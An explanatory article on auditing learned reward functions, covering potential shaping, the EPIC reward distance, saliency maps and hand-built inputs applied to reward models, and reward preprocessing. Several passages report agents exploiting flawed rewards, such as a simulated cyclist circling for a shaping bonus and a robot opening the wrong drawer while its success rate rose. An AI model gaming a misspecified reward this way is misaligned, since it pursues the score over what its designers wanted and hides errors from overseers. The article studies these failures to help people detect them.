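# Interpreting learned reward functions: saliency maps, altered inputs and reward preprocessing

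## Learned rewards and when two of them are equivalent

A learned reward function, or reward model, is a model that engineers fit to human feedback or demonstrations and then use to score what an AI system does. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, needs such a score at every step. A designer can write down the scoring rule for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for driving a car among other people, so engineers try to learn it from people. If the learned rule does not match what its users want, which is called reward misspecification, a system trained on it will pursue the wrong thing.

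In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) proposed examining learned reward models directly, before anyone trains or deploys a system on them. To their knowledge, nobody had yet applied interpretability methods for neural networks to a reward function. In 2021, Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave proposed simplifying a reward before a person looks at it. Both papers came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Both teams had to deal with the fact that two rewards can differ in every value and still lead to exactly the same behaviour.

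### States, returns and three ways to learn a reward

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of transitions. In each one, the system, called the agent, is in a state s, takes an action a, and arrives in a next state s'. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the environment's dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state.

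The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor gamma (γ) per step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.25. An optimal policy is one that has the highest expected return. The ground-truth reward is the one the designer intended, and nobody has an exact copy of it outside games and simulations.

The simplest way to learn a reward is regression. People, or a simulator that already contains the true reward, label individual transitions with numbers, and a network learns to predict the labels. In preference comparison, a person only has to pick the better of two stretches of behaviour. Training then adjusts the model until the preferred stretch tends to get the higher total reward, usually by treating the difference between the two totals as the log-odds of the person's choice.

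Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) learns a reward from expert demonstrations, without labels or comparisons. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The reward for a transition is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that the transition came from the expert, so expert-like transitions get high rewards.

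### Why an agent's behaviour is a poor test of its reward

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and argue that an agent may behave badly because training failed, even though the reward is fine, or behave well even though the reward is wrong. In their example of the second case, the user prefers A to B and B to C among three reachable states, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed until the environment changes and A becomes unreachable. The agent then goes to C, the state the user likes least.

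A rising success rate can hide an error in a learned reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed the task and opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

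This happened because the reward model could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures. It scored a success above a failure about 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is little better than chance. In most of its failures, the untrained robot hardly moved anything and scored low, so training replaced those failures with behavior that scored higher, whether it used the right drawer or the wrong one. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, while the success rate also rose. A person watching every run closely would have seen the wrong drawer open, but the problem was not visible from the success rate.

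Michaud and colleagues give another reason to examine the reward instead of the policy, which is that the reward may be easier to understand. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict where the drive will end, and the goal of getting to the airport is much simpler to describe than the route. They expect human goals to stay about as complex as they are now, or to grow more complex only slowly, while agents become more capable and their policies harder to follow. The advantage of examining the reward should therefore grow over time.

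This is an expectation rather than a finding, because the paper does not measure how hard rewards and policies are to read. The argument also has a gap, since a goal that takes five words to state may still need a large, tangled network to recognise it from camera images, and an auditor has to read that network. Michaud and colleagues themselves expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand.

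### Potential shaping

Anyone who reads a reward function needs to know which of its features matter. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies alone. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and add to the reward of every transition the quantity

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

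This is potential shaping. Engineers often use it on purpose, to give an agent hints on the way to a distant goal. To see why it is harmless, add up the extra terms along an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless episode with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so it is the same for every policy. The best policy therefore stays the best, and near-best policies stay equally close to it. Where episodes do end, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) could favour one final state over another, so Φ is usually set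 to zero at final states.

Bonuses without this form can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the bonus on each lap. With potential shaping, the agent loses the bonus it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that is not potential shaping can make the optimal policy worse.

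Two other changes are harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every return equally, so their order stays the same. If γ is below 1 and episodes never end, adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping, because setting Φ to c/(γ − 1) in every state makes γΦ − Φ equal c. If episodes can end, the constant matters, because a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to prolong them.

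Two rewards are therefore equivalent if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing in one test. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid, one of which puts a heavy penalty on a "cliff" beside the direct path. The best route is the same for both if every step goes where the agent intends, but if the floor is slippery, the best route under the cliff reward is a detour.

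A made-up example shows how much shaping can change the way a reward looks. There are two states, L and R, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. Staying in R, the goal, earns 1, and every other transition earns 0. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(L) = 2 and Φ(R) = 4.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
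| L to R | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| R to L | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3 | −3 |
| R to R | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |

The optimal policy under the shaped reward is still to go to R and stay, but a reader who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the designer wanted the agent to keep moving. In that column, staying at the goal scores −1, the same as staying away from it, and the highest entry is the single step from L to R. Under the original reward, the best achievable return is 1 from L and 2 from R. Under the shaped reward, it is −1 from L and −2 from R, lower by exactly Φ in each case. An agent at L that never moves gets −2, so crossing is still the better choice. The search for the simplest equivalent reward tries to recover something like the first column from the last.

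Demonstrations cannot show which of these columns an expert had in mind, because the expert would act identically under both. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to address this difficulty. Its classifier contains a function of the form g + γh(s') − h(s), where h is meant to absorb the shaping so that g is the reward without it. They point out that a learned reward that depends only on s and a can still include shaping, which then relies on which s' follows under the training dynamics. If the dynamics change, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the optimal policy can change too. They therefore recommend letting g depend on the state alone, and prove that under certain conditions on the environment this yields a reward that stays correct under any dynamics.

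### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If shaping and scale are irrelevant, a comparison of two rewards should ignore them. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) of Gleave and colleagues does so in two steps, the first of which removes the shaping. EPIC takes the reward for a transition from s to s', subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s', and subtracts a constant. Both averages are over randomly drawn actions and next states. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by some amount, it lowers their average by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it.

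The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a collection of transitions and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

In the two-state example, with all four transitions weighted equally, the raw columns have a correlation of 0.13. After the first step, both columns become the same four numbers (−0.125, 0.125, −0.625 and 0.625, in the order of the table), so the distance is 0.

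Gleave and colleagues tried this on rewards learned for a simulated maze, where an agent has to get around a wall to a goal. They knew the true reward and used it to produce all the training data. They collected test transitions from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward and measured their returns, where closer to zero is better.

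| Reward | Distance × 1000, random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Mixture | True return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

The distance separates good from bad among the four learned rewards, and it did so again when the researchers moved the wall. The AIRL results also show that a policy can perform well even when the reward learned alongside it is bad. The policies that AIRL trained with its two rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05, about as much as the agent trained on the ground-truth reward. The rewards' flaws appeared only when new agents, trained on them from scratch, made transitions that the first policies had never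 made. It is unclear how far this counts against AIRL in general, because Fu and colleagues had reported near-optimal behaviour from state-only rewards in changed environments, and Gleave and colleagues found AIRL's training slow and unstable.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to be misleading. It is identical to the ground truth except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement seldom reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so Mirage looks closer to the ground truth than any of the learned rewards on random rollouts, and is indistinguishable from it on expert rollouts. Yet an agent trained on Mirage fails completely. The difference shows up only on rollouts from the mixture, which gets around the wall and then strays.

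Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most 16·K·‖R‖·D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how much more often any given transition occurs under the optimal agents than in the test data. When the test data contain very few of the transitions the agent will make, K is huge and the bound is too large to be useful. Any test that only feeds inputs to a reward function and checks its outputs has the same weakness.

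Later work has found other faults in EPIC. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) objected that its random averages include impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, on which a learned reward's output is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, samples next states from a model of the dynamics. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) constructed a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from both below and above. In small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) showed that EPIC becomes unstable when the data cover only a small share of the possible transitions, and proposed a version that works better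 on such data.

None of these repairs removes the main limitation, which is that a distance can show whether a reward is right only if the other reward in the comparison is known to be right. People turn to reward learning when they don't have such a reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, but models trained on the same misleading data could well share the same mistake.

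In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) compare a reward with a person's ranking of behaviour samples instead of with the true reward. Their coefficient measures how well that ranking matches the ranking implied by the reward's returns. In a study with 11 practitioners, it helped them pick better rewards. But the person's ranking covers only the behaviour somebody thought to include, and a low score does not show what the reward actually depends on. To find that out, Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps and altered inputs, which require no correct reward for comparison, only a person who knows what the reward should depend on.

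## Saliency maps and altered inputs on learned rewards

Suppose a car learns its reward by observing human drivers. An indicator on the dashboard turns on whenever a driver brakes, so the model may learn to reward braking when the indicator is on, instead of braking when something is in the way. Michaud and colleagues use this example to explain what an audit of a reward model should look for. The model's scores would look correct on data similar to the training data, where the indicator always accompanies braking. The error is that the model depends on the indicator, and this matters once the car meets a situation where the indicator doesn't match the need to brake.

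### Gradients, blurring and handmade inputs

To find out which inputs a reward model depends on, the researchers computed the gradient of the reward, ∂R/∂(s, a, s'). For each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the reward changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. A saliency map shows the sizes of these rates over the image, but not whether increasing an input raises or lowers the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same in every state. In a neural network, the gradient varies from one transition to the next and describes only small changes around each one.

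An occlusion map uses larger changes than a gradient map. The researchers blur one region of the image, run the model again, record how much the reward changes, and repeat this across the image. Blurring removes information about an object's exact position or, if the input is several video frames, its motion. Gradients work well when each pixel has its own meaning, as in a small grid. In a large image, a model may ignore a change to one pixel but respond to a change in a whole object. In that case, an occlusion map with a blur about the size of the object is easier to read.

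Neither map shows what rule the model applies to the inputs it uses. To test a guess about the rule, Michaud and colleagues built counterfactual inputs by hand, including scenes that would never occur in the environment, and checked whether the model's output matched the guess. They recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and handmade inputs to test them, although testing by hand takes longer. They also tried four established methods for tracing a network's output back to its inputs (integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Shapley values) and found that all four performed poorly on these rewards.

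In the closest earlier work, from 2019, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos studied a given reward function less directly, by fitting decision trees to it. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions about the input. Russell and Santos then ranked the features by their importance in single states and across all states, and argued that the explanation could be trusted if the two rankings were similar. Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward may have a dangerous flaw that the simplified model lacks. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) instead uses a tree as the reward model from the start, so that the reader inspects the reward itself.

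Michaud and colleagues trained all their reward models by regression on the environment's true reward, using transitions from an expert policy. This is much easier than learning from people, whose judgments are noisy and often biased. Any mistakes in these models therefore cannot come from bad labels.

### A model that rewarded the absence of goals

The first environment was a small grid, given to the model as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. The agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. In each episode of the CoinFlipGoal version, the goal appeared at random in either the top left or the bottom right. The environment's code found the goal's position in s and checked whether the agent covered that square in s'.

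The learned model could not have been following this rule, because its gradient was large on the pixels of s' and far smaller on those of s. Michaud and colleagues conjectured that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in s' and 1 otherwise. Both rules gave the same outputs on the training data, because the goal vanished from view exactly when the agent stood on it. The researchers then built three transitions on which the rules give different outputs.

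| Altered transition | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal in the grid | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results fit the conjecture. The third shows that it was not quite right, since a model that only detected whether any goal was visible would have output 0. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model gives negative reward for the presence of goals. The saliency map could not have shown this, because it would look the same whether a visible goal raised or lowered the reward.

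The researchers next used the model in a new environment, TwoGoals, which had goals in both the top left and the bottom right. The model's outputs were wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative values instead of 0 at other times. Yet in both environments, new agents trained on the learned reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

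Michaud and colleagues call such rewards lucky, but the altered inputs suggest why they work. The output seems to fall as the number of visible goals rises. It is near 1 with none, near 0 with one, slightly negative with two, and far below zero with many. An agent that steps onto a goal hides it, so reaching a goal still scores higher than not reaching one, even though both scores are wrong. The small penalty for every step away from a goal also pushes the agent toward one.

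Michaud and colleagues describe an environment in which the learned reward would fail. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn a true return of 0. They did not build this environment, but they had already found with the first altered input that the model gives a high reward when there are no goals. The agents' returns in CoinFlipGoal and TwoGoals alone would have given no reason to expect this failure.

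### The ball and the score display

The researchers then studied two Atari video games, Breakout and Seaquest. The reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. The model's only input was s', the four latest greyscale frames, each 84 × 84 pixels. The researchers used occlusion maps because the important objects cover many pixels.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the model depended mostly on the ball. This makes sense, since the player is about to score only when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model depended mostly on the score display at the edge of the screen.

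Breakout also displays the score, but updates it one step after the point is scored, too late for the model to use. Seaquest updates it immediately, so the change is already visible in the next state, s'. The Seaquest model could therefore predict the reward by detecting whether the display had changed between frames, without recognizing the digits or using any information about the submarines. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from the screen when testing reward learning on Atari games.

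They checked this explanation by running the same models on frames without the score. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. The maps had correctly indicated which model's output would change. The researchers then trained new agents for 10 million steps, on either the true reward or the learned one, and measured their true returns. The last column below shows the true return from training on the learned reward divided by the true return from training on the true reward.

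| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

When the score display was removed, the return of the agent trained on the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout. Judging by the saliency maps, the drop should have been larger in Seaquest. Relative to the agent trained on the true reward, the Seaquest agent did better without the score display than with it.

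These figures don't show that hiding the score improves a reward model. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, even though their reward was unchanged. The agents may have used the display, or returns may vary a lot between training runs. The table has no error bars, so it is impossible to tell. But it shows no sign of the damage that the Seaquest map seemed to predict.

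The learned rewards were also poor substitutes for the true reward when the score was visible, even though the models had learned from correct labels. As with the AIRL rewards in the maze, a likely reason is that new agents reached situations missing from the training data, which here came from expert play. McKinney, Duan and colleagues later studied such "relearning" failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They point out that much research on reward learning reports only how well an agent performs when trained alongside the reward.

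### False alarms and missed faults

Michaud and colleagues mainly conclude that these tools detect changes in a reward's output, many of which have no effect on behaviour. Rescaling a reward or adding potential shaping can change nearly every output without changing the best policy, and a saliency map will show the shaping as prominently as anything else. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but lead the agent to a different state. They suggest that better tools could build on a measure such as EPIC, while Jenner and Gleave tried to remove the part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour before interpreting the rest.

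Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative, meaning that they flag major differences along with many irrelevant ones. The methods can also miss real faults, and the researchers warn that they could give engineers a false sense of security. A saliency map describes only one transition, and a handmade input tests only a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of. For example, the maze reward called Mirage was wrong only near one spot behind a wall, so its saliency maps would have looked normal everywhere else.

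Readers can also see more in a map than is there. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) warn that people usually look at a few frames and invent an explanation for the agent's strategy. They cite a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had tested only 7% of such claims experimentally. They note that the size, colour and edges of objects can affect a map, and that different saliency methods can produce conflicting maps. They recommend averaging the maps over many inputs, adding up the saliency for each object, repeating the analysis with several methods, and checking the results against behaviour. Their work is about agents, but the same problems could arise with learned rewards. Michaud and colleagues did better than most by this standard, since they tested their explanations of both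 the grid model and the Seaquest model.

### Finding informative comparisons automatically

Handmade inputs are slow to build, and somebody must first guess what might be wrong. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes a way to find some errors without inventing new scenes. In its example, a self-driving car's training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never show a dog alone. Several rewards fit these data, including one that favours stopping only when a person is there and one that also favours stopping for a dog alone.

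The system picks the most likely reward and uses gradients, saliency maps or a similar method to show a human tester how much each feature contributes to it in a familiar scene. If dogs have a low weight, the tester can reject the explanation without having to think of a scene with a dog alone in the road. The system then offers an explanation from another reward that fits the data, the tester chooses the better of the two, and the system updates its estimate of the reward. The tester must know what a correct explanation looks like. A harmless reward could also fail the test, because reward shaping changes the gradients without changing the best policy.

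*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automated the comparisons. Each explanation shows two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward per step that the model gives each one. If a car driving straight gets 4 and the same car swerving towards the next lane gets 2, a reader can guess that the model penalises swerving. Every step is an action the agent could take, so the comparison never shows an impossible scene. It can also show how the model scores a plan that takes several steps.

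The original behaviour comes from a policy trained on the reward. A search algorithm looks for a place to branch off and a good alternative from there, and rates each candidate pair by a weighted sum of six criteria:

- the two rewards differ a lot;
- the two behaviours are otherwise similar;
- the pair differs from those already shown;
- it starts where the policy strongly prefers some actions over others;
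- the alternative earns a high reward, so that a trained agent might plausibly do it;
- both stretches are short.

One version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations at random and concentrates on the promising ones. It took about 15 seconds per pair. A faster version, which took about 5 seconds per pair, departs from the original path for three steps and then follows the policy again.

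Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a simulated burning building, where the true reward was 10 for each of seven people rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations with AIRL and generated pairs to explain it. In place of a human reader, they used a small neural network, which received 46 handmade features of each stretch of behaviour, such as the number of people saved or the distance to the extinguisher. They trained it on 800 pairs to predict the average reward of each stretch and the difference between the two, and tested it on 600 new pairs.

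The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward's actual outputs. The network learned the most from pairs from the tree search and far less from randomly generated pairs, but even with 800 of the best pairs it missed much of the reward's behavior. Wehner and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few examples, or that the 46 features left out something important. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

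This is weak evidence that the pairs would help a person, who would probably read far fewer than 800 of them and would not learn from them as a network does. In the experiments, giving more weight to short pairs helped the network little or not at all, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people can keep only a few features in mind at once and may well need short pairs. The researchers tested one learned reward in one environment and recommended a user study as the next step, but no such study of these pairs seems to have appeared since.

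The method also needs a policy that has already been trained on the reward, which removes part of the reason for examining rewards directly. It only partly solves the problem of shaping. Two stretches that start in the same state have the same starting potential, but if they end in different states, the difference between their final potentials still affects the comparison. A reader could mistake that difference for something the designer wanted.

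### Tests with people

Related studies with human participants give mixed results. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants who saw altered images understood the strategies of trained agents better, but were no better at choosing the right agent for a task. The paper cites an earlier study by Huber and colleagues, in which adding saliency maps to a selection of important game states helped people no more than showing the states alone. Both studies tested explanations of agents, and it is unclear whether the results carry over to learned rewards.

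Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested explanations of reward functions with human participants. They grouped features with similar rewards so that participants had less to take in. In both test domains, participants' workload was related to the complexity of the groupings, and their understanding of the features was related to how accurately the groupings predicted the reward. A second measure of understanding, based on the behaviour the reward would lead to, was related to that accuracy in only one domain. As with the saliency maps, people can apparently learn what a reward depends on without being able to tell what an agent will do with it.

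The amount of material matters too. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, 73% of participants preferred to have both an alignment score and a picture of the trajectories when choosing between rewards. One participant said the trajectories contained all the information needed, but that going through them on paper could be very hard and slow.

Asking people only about the parts of a reward that are in doubt can reduce the work. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it. Their system looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names them in a sentence, and asks for new demonstrations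 that take them into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after watching the robot or with no guidance. The reward in this study was a weighted sum of features that already had names. By contrast, the networks that Michaud and colleagues examined took in raw pixels, so somebody first had to work out that "visible goal" was the feature to ask about.

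## Rewriting a reward function into a simpler equivalent

Potential shaping clutters a saliency map without affecting the best policy, so removing it before drawing the map would help. Jenner and Gleave (2022) developed a general way to do this in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, first presented at a workshop in 2021. Their method searches the reward functions equivalent to the learned one for the version that is easiest to read. A person then looks at a plot of that version, or applies saliency maps and altered inputs to it.

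The user chooses which rewards count as equivalent and a cost function J that is low for rewards that are easy to read. The simplified reward is the one with the lowest J among those equivalent to the original. In their experiments, Jenner and Gleave counted two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. They left out rescaling because their plots could show rewards of any size. Rescaling would also have let the search lower J by shrinking every reward towards zero.

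With this choice, finding the simplest reward means finding the right potential. Jenner and Gleave made Φ trainable, with parameters θ, and looked for the θ that gives the lowest cost to

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ_θ(s') − Φ_θ(s).

The program samples some transitions, runs the learned reward r on each, adds the current shaping term, computes the cost, and changes θ slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. Changing θ never changes the output of r, so the program doesn't need to differentiate r or access its internals. The learned reward can be a neural network, a decision tree or ordinary code, learned from any kind of feedback.

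### Sparse and smooth rewards

Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of cost function. The sparsity cost is the mean of |r|, or of log(1 + |r|), over the sampled transitions. It is low when most rewards are close to zero, which leaves a reader only a few transitions to think about. Counting the non-zero rewards would be more direct, but gradient descent cannot minimise a count, and a noisy learned reward is seldom exactly equivalent to one with many zeros.

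The smoothness cost applies the same two functions to the difference between the rewards of successive transitions. When this cost is low, the reward changes little from step to step, and a reader can follow the trend over time.

A reward function can be easy to read without being sparse. For example, it might have one value in the left half of a room and another in the right half. Jenner and Gleave therefore regard a low value of the cost function as sufficient for readability but not necessary. They suggest finding the best version of the reward under each of several cost functions and letting the user choose one of these versions.

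In the two-state example, the shaped rewards were −1, 0, −3 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 5. Minimising this total gives Φ(L) = −2 and Φ(R) = −4, which undoes the shaping and returns the original reward, with a total of 1. Minimising the smoothness cost also recovers the original reward, but only up to an added constant, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the differences between them. Over the eight possible sequences of two transitions, these differences add up to 12 for the shaped reward and 2 for the original.

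The sum of squared rewards might seem just as natural a cost, but it gives a different answer.

| Transition | Shaped reward | Lowest sum of sizes | Lowest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| L to R | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| R to L | −3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| R to R | −1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Sum of sizes | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Sum of squares | 11 | 1 | 0.7 |

All three rewards are equivalent, but the last is harder to read than the middle one because it has four non-zero values, three of which look like penalties the designer never intended. Squaring favors several small rewards over one large one, so the search spreads part of the goal's reward over the other transitions. With |r|, going from 0.1 to 0 lowers the objective as much as going from 1 to 0.9, so small rewards can go all the way to zero.

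### One representative for each class

The squared cost does have neater mathematics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, treat potential shaping as the counterpart of a gradient in physics. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) They define the divergence of a reward at a state as the sum of the rewards for leaving the state, minus γ times the sum of the rewards for entering it. A reward for staying in the state counts in both sums. In the last column of the table, the rewards for leaving L total −0.3 and those for entering it total −0.6, so the divergence at L is −0.3 − 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0, and it is also 0 at R.

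Jenner and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by shaping, exactly one has zero divergence everywhere, and that it has the smallest sum of squares. Any reward splits in exactly one way into a divergence-free part, which is this smallest reward, and a shaping part. The two parts are at right angles, so their sums of squares add up to that of the whole reward. The original two-state reward has a sum of squares of 1, of which 0.7 belongs to the divergence-free part and 0.3 to the shaping part.

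This is useful for comparing rewards, because equivalent rewards all turn into the same one. Unlike EPIC's, the calculation uses only transitions that can occur. But the result depends on how much weight each transition gets, and the table shows that it is not always readable.

### Results in small grids

Jenner and Gleave began with grids of 10 × 10 squares, where a single picture can show the whole reward. Each square has five colours, one for the reward for staying there and four for leaving in each direction. Φ was a table with a separate value for each square.

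In the Goal grid, the true reward was 1 at a square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. The researchers shaped it with three different potentials: the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. With the distance as the potential and γ close to 1, each step towards the goal gets about −1 and each step away gets about +1, so the picture seems to show a reward for avoiding the goal. Preprocessing turned all three versions back into something close to the original and left the unshaped reward almost unchanged.

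In the Path grid, the true reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal. It was not sparse, so its sparsity cost was fairly high, but the shaped versions had even higher costs. Preprocessing again recovered something similar to the original. Using |r| or the logarithm for the sparsity cost made little difference in either grid, though in Path the logarithm gave a slightly less symmetrical picture.

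The learned rewards were much harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some by preference comparison, on choices computed from the true reward, and others by AIRL, on demonstrations from an expert policy. Preprocessing usually made the goal somewhat easier to see in the rewards learned from preferences, but they still looked very noisy and were not easy to understand. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. This fits the EPIC results from the maze, where AIRL's rewards were also far from the true reward even with shaping removed.

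Preprocessing can remove shaping completely, but much of the ordinary noise remains because the grid has about 500 rewards and Φ has only 100 values to adjust. If every reward contained an independent random error of the same typical size, the best possible shaping would reduce the sum of squared errors by only about a fifth.

### Results in mountain car

In mountain car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so no picture can show every transition. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time during five episodes driven by an expert policy. They used small neural networks for the learned rewards and for most of the potentials.

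They trained two rewards by preference comparison. For one, they generated the preferences from the true reward with some randomness, so that the better stretch of driving usually won. For the other, they first shaped the true reward with the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. They did this to imitate people, who tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it.

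Preprocessing made both learned rewards clearly simpler, especially the one from shaped preferences, but both curves remained noisy. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on the true reward and three shaped versions of it. For the two simpler shapings, the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. For the most complex shaping, the result was much simpler than the input, and the costs based on |r| performed worse.

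The evaluation relies entirely on the researchers' own reading of these plots. They did not measure readability or ask other people to interpret the rewards. Nor did they plant a fault in a reward to see whether preprocessing makes it easier to find, a test that would be closer to what an auditor needs.

### Whether leftover noise is real error

Jenner and Gleave infer that the noise left in the mountain car plots probably shows errors in the learned rewards accurately. If a learned reward were just a shaped version of the true one, preprocessing should have removed the noise, as it did in the check. They draw a similar conclusion from the grids, where the methods seem to have learned something other than a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward.

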